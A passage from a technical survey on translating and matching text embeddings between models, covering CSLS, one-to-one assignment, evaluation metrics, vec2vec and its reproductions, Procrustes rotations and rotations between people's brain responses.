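CSLS(y, x) = 2 cos(y, x) − r_T(y) − r_S(x)

Here r_T(y) is the average cosine between the output y and its k nearest candidates, and r_S(x) is the average cosine between the candidate x and its k nearest outputs. A hub is close to many outputs, so its r_S is high and its score falls. *Improving Word Translation via Two-Stage Contrastive Learning* (2022) points out that r_T(y) can be ignored when ranking candidates for a single output, because it is the same for every candidate.

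We can apply this to the five texts with k = 2. The outputs closest to target 5 have cosines of 0.93 and 0.92 with it, so its r_S is 0.925. For target 1, the two highest cosines are 0.92 and 0.85, which gives 0.885. Leaving out r_T, the scores for output 1 are

target 1: 2 × 0.92 − 0.885 = 0.955

target 5: 2 × 0.93 − 0.925 = 0.935

Outputs 1 to 4 now match their correct targets, but output 5 still matches target 4. Top-1 accuracy has risen from 0 to 0.8 with no change to the translator.

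The effect can also be large on real data. Conneau and colleagues searched for the Italian translations of 2,000 English sentences among 200,000 candidates. With the same map, switching from plain cosine to CSLS raised accuracy from 42.6% to 66.1%. They set k to 10, but values of 5 and 50 gave essentially the same results. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also reports better top-1 accuracy with CSLS.

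CSLS requires a batch of outputs and candidates but no known pairs, so it doesn't reveal the correct matches. An alternative, the inverted softmax, converts similarities into probabilities. *MINER* (2026) notes that the inverted softmax has a temperature setting that must be tuned on held-out data.

Conneau and colleagues also used CSLS to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They matched each of the 10,000 most frequent source words to its best candidate under CSLS and averaged the cosines of these pairs. This average required no known translations, yet it closely tracked the true translation accuracy. It was probably informative because training kept the map close to a rotation, which can't move vectors closer together.

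### One-to-one assignment

Nearest-neighbour search handles each output separately, so several outputs can pick the same candidate. If every output has exactly one partner in the set, researchers can instead look for the one-to-one matching π with the highest total similarity:

π* = arg max over π of Σᵢ cos(yᵢ, x_π(i))

(Jha and colleagues' paper has an arg min in this formula too.) There are N! possible matchings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in time that grows with the cube of N. In *A Discriminative Latent-Variable Model for Bilingual Lexicon Induction* (2018), Ruder, Cotterell and colleagues found this too slow for vocabularies of 200,000 words, so they considered only the most similar candidates for each word. They credit the one-to-one rule with most of their improvement over a method that allows repeats. One reason they give is that the rule allows a hub only one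 partner.

For the five texts, the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity gets 1, 2 and 3 right and swaps 4 and 5. Its total is 4.53, while the correct matching has 4.50. The highest-scoring matching can't be fully correct when every output is most similar to a wrong candidate, as here. Going from each text to the one its output is most similar to eventually leads round a loop, in this case from 4 to 5 and back to 4. Starting from the correct matching, giving every output in the loop its most similar candidate raises the total.

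One-to-one assignment uses information that the individual translations don't contain. If a translator works for 8,191 texts and outputs nonsense for the last one, that text will usually still be matched correctly, because only one candidate is left. This is fine for matching two complete sets, but searching for each translation's match independently is a better test of how much the translation reveals about its own text.

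The assumption that each item has exactly one partner can also be false. Ruder and colleagues expect it to fail for languages in which words take many forms, because several words in one language may correspond to several in the other. In vec2vec's training data, no text in one set has a partner in the other. Dar's method works with similar data, so it pairs each embedding with the average of several neighbours.

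### Near misses

Top-1 accuracy gives a translator no more credit for ranking the right passage second, behind another passage from the same article, than for ranking it last. Near misses are evidence that two models arrange texts similarly, so top-1 accuracy can understate how much they share. The answer key can also be incomplete. Dinu and colleagues observed that many of the translations they counted as errors were correct but missing from their dictionary.

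Recall and mean rank give credit for near misses, but mean rank can mislead in other ways. This table shows the expected scores of five hypothetical translators with 8,192 candidates. The last column is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/rᵢ, which *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) uses to score translated features of language models.

| What the translator does | Top-1 accuracy | Recall at 16 | Mean rank | Mean reciprocal rank |
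|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conveys nothing | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 4,096.5 | 0.001 |
| Conveys one yes-or-no feature | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 2,048.5 | 0.002 |
| Conveys which of 100 topics | 0.012 | 0.20 | 41.5 | 0.06 |
| Right for 99% of texts, random for 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 42.0 | 0.99 |
| Always ranks the partner second | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.50 |

One yes-or-no feature halves the mean rank but barely changes the other scores. The translator that conveys only topic has almost the same mean rank as the one that is right 99% of the time, because a few very bad misses can dominate the average. Jha and colleagues' translator from GTE to E5 had a top-1 accuracy of 0.99 but a mean rank of 5.19, so the 1% it missed must have had an average rank of roughly 420. A mean rank well below chance shows that a translator conveys some information about the texts, but possibly only their topic.

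Recall at a small k better answers the objection about near-duplicates. A top-1 accuracy of 0 with a recall at 16 of 1 means that the translator always ranks the partner among the top 16 candidates but never first. The right k depends on the collection. Recall at 16 allows for up to 15 near-duplicates ranked ahead of the partner, which would not be enough for an email archive with 50 copies of the same form letter.

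## The two tests applied to the same translators

Jha and colleagues report both the average cosine and the matching scores of their translators, so their tables show how often the two tests disagree. The four results below cover every combination of high and low scores. "Untranslated" means they compared one model's embeddings directly with the other's, which is possible because their five main models all produce 768-dimensional embeddings.

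| Models | Test texts | Candidates | Average cosine | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stella to GTE | Natural Questions | 8,192 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GTR to E5 | Medical records (MIMIC) | 8,192 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 1,414 |
| E5 to Stella, untranslated | Natural Questions | 8,192 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Granite to GTR, untranslated | Natural Questions | 8,192 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 4,169 |

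The translator from GTR to E5 has a high cosine similarity on medical records, but its nearest-neighbour matches are wrong about 99% of the time. Raw E5 and Stella embeddings look unrelated by cosine, yet nearest-neighbour matching pairs practically all of them correctly. The translator's output does carry some information about the record, since its mean rank is better than the roughly 4,096 expected by chance. That rank falls between 2,048 and 1,024, the mean ranks expected from knowing one and two yes-or-no features of the record.

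Translation contributed less to the result in the first row than it seems to. Stella and GTE share the BERT backbone, and nearest-neighbour matching already pairs their raw embeddings perfectly, at an average cosine of 0.56. Translation raised the cosine by 0.36 but could not improve the matching.

### Comparing translators into different models

The two tests also give conflicting results for translations between unrelated models. Jha and colleagues trained a translator between GTE and a Qwen embedding model 37 times its size, and tested it with 1,024 candidates. From GTE to Qwen, the average cosine was 0.50 and top-1 accuracy was 0.92. From Qwen to GTE, the cosine was much higher, at 0.84, but accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.88.

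The translations out of CLIP, the model of images and text, are even harder to judge by cosine. These results are for Natural Questions texts with 8,192 candidates:

| From CLIP to | Average cosine | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE | 0.75 | 0.00 | 2,679 |
| Granite | 0.74 | 0.72 | 4.5 |
| E5 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 1,692 |
| Stella | 0.72 | 0.61 | 22.5 |
| GTR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 155 |

The translator with the highest cosine similarity also has the worst mean rank, partly because each row has a different target model with its own offset.

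Translations into CLIP rank in the same order by cosine and by accuracy. Granite comes first, with a cosine of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.35, followed by Stella (0.77 and 0.31), GTR (0.73 and 0.13), E5 (0.64 and 0.01) and GTE (0.62 and 0.00). The two rankings also agree, with few exceptions, for vec2vec's translations into each of the five text models. Cosine therefore seems a reasonable way to compare vec2vec translators that share a target model and a set of texts, although translators with similar cosines can differ widely in accuracy. On medical records, the cosines of the four translators into E5 range only from 0.82 to 0.86, while their accuracies range from 0.01 to 0.54.

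Jha and colleagues also used the Granite-to-CLIP translator to search for images. They took 5,000 captioned photographs from the COCO dataset, embedded the captions with Granite, translated those embeddings into CLIP's space and looked for the matching photographs among CLIP's image embeddings. The average cosine was only 0.23, but the right photograph was among the top 16 for 23% of captions, compared with 0.3% by chance. The right photograph's mean rank was 234.

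When the captions were embedded by CLIP itself, which had trained on pairs of images and captions, the average cosine was still only 0.30, but 75% of the photographs were in the top 16 and the mean rank was 23. Mean rank improved tenfold while cosine rose by 0.07.

### Higher cosine, lower accuracy

On medical records, vec2vec often raised the cosine similarity between related models' embeddings but made them harder to match. The table gives the scores before and after translation, again with 8,192 candidates.

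| Models | Average cosine | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to E5 | 0.69 → 0.86 | 0.98 → 0.54 | 1.04 → 17.7 |
| E5 to GTE | 0.69 → 0.87 | 0.98 → 0.60 | 1.09 → 32.6 |
| Stella to E5 | 0.35 → 0.85 | 0.59 → 0.51 | 12.7 → 26.3 |
| E5 to Stella | 0.35 → 0.75 | 0.86 → 0.46 | 2.5 → 32.1 |

Translating from GTE to E5 raised the share of wrong matches from 2% to 46%, even though the cosines alone would suggest that translation had helped. The records and the candidates were the same before and after, so the translator must have lost or distorted information that distinguishes one record from another. GTE and Stella were the only pair whose matching did not get worse, with an accuracy of 1.00 throughout.

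The accuracy of 0.01 for translation from GTR to E5 is mainly due to the translator. Medical records share many standard phrases, but E5's embeddings still distinguish them, since raw GTE embeddings find the right E5 embedding 98% of the time among the same 8,192 candidates. GTR's embeddings must also contain a good deal of identifying information, because vec2vec's translations from GTR to Granite find the right record 51% of the time.

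The likely cause is that the translators were trained only on Natural Questions. Translating from GTE to E5 lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point on Natural Questions, 9 points on tweets and 44 points on medical records. The translator may have learned to move embeddings into E5's region without learning to preserve the differences between medical records. That would raise the cosine similarity for every record, because all E5 embeddings have a large component in common.

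On their project page, Jha and colleagues explain "preserving their geometry" as a high cosine between translated and ideal embeddings. They also describe the translators as robust to texts unlike the training data. On medical records, the cosines stay between 0.66 and 0.91. But in the fourteen directions between unrelated models, top-1 accuracy falls from at least 0.82 on Natural Questions to between 0.01 and 0.60 on medical records, and it is below 0.30 in eleven of them.

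### Optimal transport as a baseline

The untranslated baseline can fail simply because two models' coordinates differ. Jha and colleagues therefore also tested an optimal transport baseline. Its task is easier than vec2vec's in one respect, because it receives both models' embeddings of the same test texts and only has to pair them.

The result is a table of weights, P, in which Pᵢⱼ says how strongly source embedding i is matched to target embedding j. To obtain a vector whose cosine they could measure, Jha and colleagues took the weighted average of the target embeddings vⱼ:

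vᵢ′ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ vⱼ / Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ

They computed the ranks from the weights themselves, so the correct partner ranks first if it has the largest weight.

This baseline and vec2vec both reached an average cosine of 0.83 from GTR to E5 on Natural Questions. The baseline's top-1 accuracy was 0.00, and vec2vec's was 0.84.

The baseline's cosine seems to depend almost entirely on the target model. On medical records, it was 0.93 when translating into E5 from Granite, GTR or Stella, and 0.87 when translating into Granite from any of the other four models. A constant guess would produce this pattern. If the weights are spread almost evenly over the candidates, vᵢ′ is close to the mean target embedding for every text, and its average cosine is about ‖m‖, the length of that mean.

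Some of the baseline's scores are lower, but they too fit an explanation based on the offset. If the weights single out one wrong target for each text, the average cosine should be that of mismatched pairs, or ‖m‖². For a given target and set of texts, the lower scores should then be close to the squares of the higher ones, and they are:

| Test texts | Target | Higher score | Its square | Lower score |
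|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | CLIP | 0.76–0.77 | 0.58–0.59 | 0.59 |
| Natural Questions | GTR | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Medical records | GTR | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.69–0.70 |
| Medical records | Stella | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Medical records | GTE | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

This is an inference from the published scores, since Jha and colleagues do not report how evenly the weights were spread. Their results on medical records support it. The baseline matched Stella to E5 with an accuracy of 1.00 and GTR to E5 with 0.00, but its cosine was 0.93 both times. Nearly even weights can produce this result, because slightly more weight on the right partner is enough to rank it first but barely changes the average.

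If the inference is right, two unrelated medical records have an average cosine of about 0.93², or 0.86, in E5's space. In that case, translations from GTE to E5 are on average no closer to their true targets than two random records are to each other. Translations from GTR, with an average cosine of 0.82, are farther away. Nearest-neighbour matching still finds the right record for more than half of the GTE translations, presumably because their displacement lowers the cosines with all the candidates by similar amounts.

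On medical records, cosine also ranks the baseline well ahead of vec2vec. Between unrelated models, the baseline had the higher cosine in 12 of the 14 directions and tied in another. But its accuracy never exceeded 0.02, and its mean ranks were all above 3,700, while vec2vec's mean ranks were between 18 and 1,414.

The constant guess may also explain why the baseline's cosine from Qwen to GTE, 0.85, was slightly higher than vec2vec's 0.84. Jha and colleagues suggest that the large gap in performance between the two models may be the cause. But the baseline also scored 0.85 from CLIP to GTE, so 0.85 is probably the mean GTE embedding's score on these texts.

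### Successes on Natural Questions and tweets

On Natural Questions, vec2vec's top-1 accuracy was between 0.82 and 1.00 in all twenty directions among the five text models. Jha and colleagues tested it on 65,536 texts, divided into eight candidate sets of 8,192. In the six directions among the BERT-based models E5, GTE and Stella, the accuracy is weak evidence for the method because the raw embeddings already matched correctly at least 99% of the time.

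In the other fourteen directions, which are the real test, the untranslated embeddings and optimal transport both had an accuracy of 0.00, even though optimal transport had the right candidates. vec2vec averaged 0.95, with mean ranks between 1.02 and 2.88. Its lowest accuracy, 0.82 from E5 to GTR, is more than 6,000 times the chance rate. As argued earlier, matching this accurate without paired training implies that the two models' clouds share structure, at least for texts like those used in training.

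The cosines in these fourteen directions range from 0.74 to 0.87 and are much less conclusive. If we use the optimal transport scores to estimate ‖m‖, the earlier conversion formula turns the 0.83 from GTR to E5 into a centred cosine of about 0.45, and the 0.75 from GTE to GTR into about 0.51. Both correspond to angles of around 60 degrees. These estimates depend on the outputs having the same mean and spread as the targets, but they suggest that the translations resemble their targets much less closely than the raw scores imply. An angle of this size can still be small enough for matching to succeed, as the calculation for random directions showed.

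The translators also worked well on tweets, which are more colloquial than the training texts. Top-1 accuracy was at least 0.80 in nineteen of the twenty directions, and 0.53 from GTR to E5, though the test was easier because there were only 800 candidates. Cosine similarity was again a poor guide to accuracy. From GTR to E5, optimal transport had a higher cosine than vec2vec (0.87 versus 0.80) but found the right tweet only about 1% of the time.

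Cosine similarity was just as insensitive to the amount of training data, as described earlier. Mean rank was erratic in that experiment. When the training data increased from 50,000 to 100,000 GTE embeddings, accuracy improved from 0.81 to 0.85 but mean rank worsened from 3.9 to 4.5, probably because of a few very bad misses.

### Attribute inference

Jha and colleagues also tested whether translations reveal what a text is about. They embedded a list of labels with the target model and looked for the labels closest to each translation. For tweets, the labels were 19 topics, and a translation passed if the closest one was correct. For medical records, the labels were 2,673 disease descriptions, and a translation passed if at least one of the closest ten applied to the patient.

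This test is closer than matching to what an attacker wants to do, because the attacker needs no candidate embeddings of the hidden texts. It also counts partial information. When vec2vec translated embeddings from Granite to GTE, it identified the right medical record 8% of the time but found a correct disease for 36% of records, compared with 13% for untranslated embeddings. Jha and colleagues note that very few of the disease descriptions appear in the training data, and take the result as evidence that the latent space is universal.

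From GTE to E5 on medical records, attribute inference agrees with matching rather than with cosine. It found a correct disease for 63% of records without translation and 37% with it. Translation lowered this share in all six directions among the BERT-based models, including the two between GTE and Stella, where matching stayed perfect. From GTR to E5, the share was 9% with or without translation, so translation brought no measurable gain despite a cosine of 0.82.

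Even where translation helped, much of the medical information was lost or became hard to extract. Jha and colleagues found a correct disease for 9% to 36% of records when they used vec2vec to translate between unrelated models, compared with 76% (Granite) to 100% (GTE) when they used a single model for both the records and the labels.

Attribute inference has a weakness that matching avoids. A translator that outputs the same vector for every patient would return the same ten diseases each time, and it would be right whenever a patient had one of them. If the ten included some common conditions, it could score well above zero. The test therefore needs a constant guess as a baseline, as well as the untranslated embeddings.

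The scores on tweets are also hard to interpret, because a higher score does not mean a more faithful translation. vec2vec found the right topic for 24% to 38% of tweets, and in eight directions it did better than either model did with its own embeddings and labels. Translation cannot add information about a tweet that the source embedding lacks, so the gain must come from noise or from how the embeddings lie relative to the topic names.

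### Attempts to reproduce the results

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, ran vec2vec again on Natural Questions with the same five models and 8,192 candidates. Their team includes Phillip Isola, a co-author of the original Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They averaged over five random seeds, on the grounds that without pairs there is no way to tell which run is best. The results were far worse than those of the selected runs:

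| Models | Mean rank, Jha and colleagues | Mean rank, Schnaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stella to GTE | 1.00 | 1,143 |
| GTE to E5 | 5.19 | 2,345 |
| Stella to E5 | 1.00 | 2,538 |
| Granite to GTR | 1.19 | 3,335 |
| GTR to E5 | 2.88 | 4,000 |
| GTR to GTE | 2.31 | 4,333 |

Five of the ten pairs they tested were at or near chance. For the related models in the first three rows, the average run was much worse than not translating at all.

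Unstable training explains part of the gap. Schnaus and colleagues measure the share of wrong candidates that are closer than the right one, which is 0 for perfect matching and 0.5 for chance. If one run in five matched perfectly and the rest stayed at chance, as the seed study by Jha and colleagues roughly suggests for unrelated models, the average would be 0.40, but the seven unrelated pairs averaged 0.48.

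The difference is larger for related models. Jha and colleagues reported that 14 of 15 runs converged for such a pair, but the average of 0.29 from GTE to E5 could be that low only if more than half of the runs failed completely or most failed partly. Schnaus and colleagues trained on 250,000 passages per model instead of a million, which may have contributed but is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since vec2vec had already worked well with only 50,000 embeddings from one of the two models.

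These failures show that a typical vec2vec run is much less reliable than the published tables suggest. They are not evidence that the models lack a common structure, because simpler methods that fit a rotation aligned nearly all of the same pairs from the same data.

Results in neuroscience were also weaker when averaged over seeds. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) used rotations, fitted without pairs, to translate between different people's brain responses to images. After a step that made the rotations consistent across all eight people, the right image came first 82% of the time and had a mean rank of 2.11. When Schnaus and colleagues averaged over ten seeds, the mean ranks for individual pairs of people ranged from 7 to 115. These are still far better than chance, which would be about 450 judging by their other scores, but much worse than 2.11. The consistency step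 may account for some of the difference.

vec2vec has failed most clearly on images and text. Schnaus and colleagues found it close to chance when translating between vision models and language models on COCO. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, reused their stored embeddings and made their own vec2vec runs for 21 pairs of models with five seeds each. They counted a run as failed if more than 5% of wrong captions were closer than the right one, and all 105 runs failed, with an average of 48%. On a separate set of 1,000 photographs, the translations found the right photograph for a caption 0.1% of the time, which is exactly chance.

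The Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis covers only models with the same modality, so it does not predict success here. The training sets were also small, with about 41,000 images and as many texts. But the embeddings contained enough information for a match. Yin and colleagues combined the vision models' embeddings into one space and the language models' into another. A rotation fitted between the two spaces without image–text pairs worked for all 21 pairs of models and all five seeds, while vec2vec again failed every time on the same spaces.

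Yin and colleagues also propose a way to detect failed translations without known pairs. They match a set of images to a set of texts using one pair of models, repeat the matching with other models and check how often the results agree. In a test on 161 fitted maps, 124 of which had failed, a successful map had higher agreement than a failed one 97% of the time. Ranking the maps by their training objective put the successful one ahead 87% of the time. A similar check could remove the need for paired data when choosing among vec2vec runs, but it requires several models' embeddings of the same inputs on each side, so an attacker who has stolen vectors from a single unknown model could not use it.

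## Alignment by rotation alone

A flexible translator can raise its average cosine by bending the source space or by moving its outputs towards the target mean. An orthogonal map can do neither. It is a matrix W with WᵀW = I, so for any two embeddings x and x′

(Wx) · (Wx′) = xᵀWᵀWx′ = x · x′

Requiring the map to be orthogonal rules out the earlier construction, in which each latent was a common vector m plus a scaled-down copy of the embedding, because an orthogonal map can't add m or shrink the embedding. If researchers centre both models' embeddings first, the rotated embeddings also have mean zero, so no common offset can inflate the cosine similarity.

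Under this restriction, a high cosine also limits how much the two models' distances can differ. Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the two models' centred embeddings of text i, scaled to length 1, and let eᵢ = ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖. By the triangle inequality, the distance between texts i and j differs between the models by at most eᵢ + eⱼ. Since eᵢ² = 2 − 2 cos(Wxᵢ, yᵢ), a cosine of 0.99 for both texts limits the difference to about 0.28. A cosine of 0.50 for both gives a limit of 2, which is no constraint because two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart.

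### Fitting a rotation to known pairs

Given n matching pairs of embeddings (aᵢ, bᵢ), all of length 1, the orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix W that minimises Σᵢ ‖Waᵢ − bᵢ‖². Each term equals 2 − 2(Waᵢ · bᵢ), so minimising the sum is equivalent to maximising the total cosine similarity. That total is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of WM, where M = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢᵀ.

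The singular value decomposition writes M as USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with entries sₖ ≥ 0. Then

tr(WM) = tr(WUSVᵀ) = tr(VᵀWUS) = Σₖ sₖZₖₖ, where Z = VᵀWU

Z is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The total is therefore largest when Z is the identity matrix, which gives

W = VUᵀ

This takes a single computation, with no random seed and no settings to tune. (For embeddings written as rows, the solution is the transpose, UVᵀ.)

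In the three-word example, the formula recovers the quarter turn from A to B exactly. An unrestricted linear map from A to the stretched model C also fits perfectly, but the best orthogonal map reaches an average cosine of only 0.97 because A and C differ in shape.

### Finding the rotation without pairs

Dar's method, mini-vec2vec, constructs approximate pairs from unpaired data and then applies the Procrustes formula to them. For models A and B, the steps are:

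1. Centre each model's embeddings and scale them to length 1.
2. Divide each model's embeddings into 20 clusters, separately, and compute the cluster centres.
3. Match A's centres to B's. If Sᴬ and Sᴮ are the tables of cosines among the centres within each model, look for the matching π that maximises Σᵢⱼ Sᴬ(i, j) Sᴮ(π(i), π(j)).
4. Describe every text by its cosines to the centres in its own model, listed in matching order. Pair each embedding from A with the average of the 50 embeddings from B that have the most similar descriptions.
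5. Fit a rotation to these pseudo-pairs.
6. Refine it by rotating A's embeddings, pairing each with the average of its 50 nearest neighbours in B's space, and fitting again.

Step 3 assumes that the clusters reflect recurring themes that both models separate, even though the models have embedded different texts. Twenty centres can be matched in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, so Dar uses an approximate search. The clusters also vary from run to run, so mini-vec2vec repeats steps 2 and 3 thirty times and uses all 600 centres in step 4, where the good matchings outweigh the occasional bad one.

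Each description in step 4 is a relative representation, a list of cosines to anchors. Moschella and colleagues used these lists to compare FastText and Word2Vec, but their method needs known pairs of anchors. Mini-vec2vec uses cluster centres as anchors instead and pairs them using only the similarities among the centres.

The pseudo-pairs are crude, partly because an average of 50 neighbours lies closer to the mean than a typical embedding does. An ordinary least-squares map would shrink its outputs to match, but a rotation preserves the length of each vector.

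The refinement in step 6 loosens the restriction slightly. In each round, Dar averages the old matrix with the newly fitted one, W ← ½W + ½W_new. The average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal, because it shortens any vector that the two matrices send in different directions. If those directions are perpendicular, the vector shrinks to 0.71 times its original length. The final map is therefore linear but may shrink some directions more than others. Dar notes that giving the new matrix more weight raises the cosine without necessarily improving the ranks.

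After 50 to 100 such rounds, the method divides A's embeddings into 500 clusters and uses their rotated centres as the starting point for clustering B's embeddings. It then fits the rotation once more, using the resulting pairs of centres. Dar found that doing this last step once helped, but repeating it made the alignment slightly worse.

### Near-perfect matching at moderate cosines

Dar tested mini-vec2vec on the same five text models as Jha and colleagues, using 60,000 texts from Natural Questions. Of these, 8,192 were the test set, and each model in a pair embedded a different half of the rest. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. The scores below are averages over three runs, shown next to the published accuracy of the selected vec2vec runs.

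| Models | Centred cosine, first rotation | Centred cosine, final | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank | vec2vec top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR to E5 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 0.84 |
| E5 to GTR | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.82 |
| Stella to GTR | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| GTR to Granite | 0.31 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| GTE to Stella | 0.42 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

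Across all twenty directions, top-1 accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00, while the centred cosines were only 0.49 to 0.71. A translation was on average about 45 to 60 degrees from its target, but it was almost always closer to that target than to any of the other 8,191 candidates.

For GTE and GTR, Dar used 30 clusters instead of 20 because with 20 the method often settled on a worse solution. Dar presumably needed known pairs to notice this. Missing it would have done little harm, since the poor runs still had an accuracy of about 90%, whereas a failed vec2vec run is usually close to chance.

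Dar warns that cosine can mislead as a measure of success, because centring lowers it and because methods like vec2vec, which move vectors into a third, latent space, have the advantage that they can change the geometry. Jha and colleagues computed their main scores in the target space, so any such advantage in those scores must come from the flexible maps into and out of the latent space.

The two papers' cosines are in fact compatible. From GTE to GTR, Dar's centred cosine is 0.52. If the mean makes up 0.70 of the length of GTR's embeddings, as the optimal transport scores suggested, the earlier conversion formula gives a raw cosine of

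0.70² + (1 − 0.70²) × 0.52 ≈ 0.76

vec2vec's raw cosine for the same direction was 0.75. This is only an estimate, because it relies on an inferred mean and assumes that outputs and targets vary equally, but it suggests that vec2vec's ability to bend the space brought little or no gain in closeness.

Dar's final matrix may not be exactly orthogonal, so GeoWarP, which Schnaus and colleagues developed from mini-vec2vec, provides a stricter test. It starts by matching clusters in a similar way, then alternates between matching individual embeddings one to one and applying the Procrustes formula, without averaging matrices. On Natural Questions, the share of wrong candidates closer than the right one averaged 0.0000 to four decimal places over the ten pairs of models and five seeds, compared with 0.0003 for mini-vec2vec and 0.41 for vec2vec. With 8,192 candidates, fewer than one wrong text on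 average ranked ahead of the right one, so a strict rotation is enough to identify texts across these models.

The models may still place texts at different distances from each other. Even at Dar's highest average cosine, 0.71, the limit derived above allows the distance between two texts to differ by up to about 1.5 from one model to the other.

### Rotations between people's brain responses

*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* measured both identification and distances. Eight people had each viewed up to 10,000 photographs in a scanner, up to three times each. The researchers learned the rotations only from photographs that a single person had seen, and tested them on 515 that all eight had seen.

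They first trained a separate encoder for each person, which reduced about 85,000 measurements of brain activity to an embedding of 128 numbers. They trained it to give repeated viewings of the same photograph similar embeddings. They then applied mini-vec2vec to each pair of people, replacing every averaged matrix with the nearest orthogonal one so that the final map was a strict rotation.

Different random starts led to different rotations, some of them poor. The researchers therefore computed ten candidates for each of the 56 ordered pairs of people and chose among them without using any paired images. Correct rotations should be consistent, so rotating from person s to person t and then to person p should have the same effect as rotating directly from s to p. The agreement between two rotations Q and R in d dimensions is

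tr(QᵀR) / d

which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers searched for the set of 56 rotations with the highest average agreement over all ordered triples of people. In 100 repetitions, the search found the same set 63 times, and the other sets were about equally accurate.

This kind of selection avoids the doubt about how Jha and colleagues chose their best vec2vec runs. It requires at least three spaces, but an attacker with vectors from one unknown model could in principle get the other two from known models.

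The next table compares the chosen rotations with other maps. The paired methods used up to 485 additional shared photographs for each pair of people. Ridge regression is a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. The last column gives the correlation between two people's distances for the same pairs of photographs.

| Map | Paired photographs used | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank | Correlation of distances |
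|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | no | 0.78 | 2.70 | 0.63 |
| Rotation | yes | 0.88 | 1.68 | 0.63 |
| Ridge regression | yes | 0.89 | 1.64 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary linear regression | yes | 0.77 | 3.15 | 0.58 |
| Each person mapped into a language model's space | no | 0.35 | 7.93 | 0.76 |

Random matching would give an accuracy of 0.002 and a mean rank of 258. Most of the gap between 0.78 and 0.89 comes from having to find the rotation without pairs. With pairs, allowing other linear maps adds less than 0.01. Ordinary linear regression did slightly worse than the unpaired rotation, probably because it overfitted the few available pairs.

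The correlation of distances is 0.63 for both rotations because a rotation can't change distances. Two people's distances therefore agree only partly, even though the right photograph usually came first. The last row has the highest agreement on distances but the lowest accuracy. For that row, the researchers mapped each person's responses to a language model's embeddings of the photographs' captions. That mapping probably preserved broad themes better than the details that identify a photograph.

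Some of the disagreement is measurement noise. For one participant, the encoder matched two viewings of the same photograph 99% of the time, but the distances from the two viewings had a correlation of only 0.60. The paper says that claiming the distances are nearly equal would require direct tests beyond matching. It also cautions that all eight encoders had the same design and training objective, which may have contributed to the alignment.

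A rotation worked much less well between brains and artificial models, even with paired data. Rotating embeddings from the vision model DINOv2 to match the brain embeddings identified the right photograph 24% of the time, compared with 51% for ridge regression. The model's embeddings evidently contain much of the relevant information, but it is arranged differently.

### Why a freer map can transfer worse

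CLIP and similar models embed images and texts in one space, so a map fitted on images can be tested on texts. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, did this for three pairs of independently trained models. They used paired data, fitting a rotation between the two models' embeddings of the same images. On photographs of pets, the rotation raised the average cosine between the two models' image embeddings from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9. The same rotation also brought their text embeddings much closer together.

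These cosines overstate the effect of the rotation. Gupta and colleagues subtract the source mean before rotating and add the target mean afterwards, using separate means for images and texts. Guessing the target mean every time would therefore also score well. Class matching is better evidence, because centring barely affects it. A rotation fitted on images from 10 to 15 classes worked almost as well on the remaining classes, and a rotation fitted on pets carried over to a dataset of everyday objects.

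Two more flexible maps, an unrestricted linear map and a small neural network, produced higher cosines between images than the rotation did, but they did worse on texts and when matching images to class names. This suggests that the extra closeness came from fitting peculiarities of the images.

Balestriero and LeCun found the same pattern when they connected an image model to a text model to generate captions. They fitted each map on about 30,000 captioned Flickr photographs and scored the generated captions by their agreement with captions written by people. On Flickr, an unrestricted linear map scored slightly higher than a rotation, 0.53 against 0.50. On COCO, another set of photographs, the rotation scored 0.80, the linear map 0.64 and a small neural network 0.59.

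Gupta and colleagues also explain why one rotation can serve both images and texts. Let f(x) and g(y) be one model's embeddings of image x and text y, and f̃(x) and g̃(y) the other's. Training depends only on the dot products between images and texts, which are similar across models. Suppose they are equal, so that f(x) · g(y) = f̃(x) · g̃(y), and that both spaces have the same number of dimensions. The dot products with enough different texts determine f̃(x) through a set of linear equations, so f̃(x) = Af(x) for some matrix A. Both models scale their embeddings to length 1, so A must preserve the length of every image embedding. If the images are varied enough, A must therefore be orthogonal. Substituting Af(x) for f̃(x) in the equality then gives g̃(y) = Ag(y).

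Balestriero and LeCun prove that certain encoders trained separately on images and on text differ only by a rotation. Their proof assumes that training treats the same scenes as related for both images and text, and that the best solution is unique up to rotation. Next-token prediction, the objective used to train most language models, constrains the geometry less. It determines the embeddings at best up to an invertible linear map, so two models could predict equally well and still put different distances between the same texts.

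### Matching images to words without pairs

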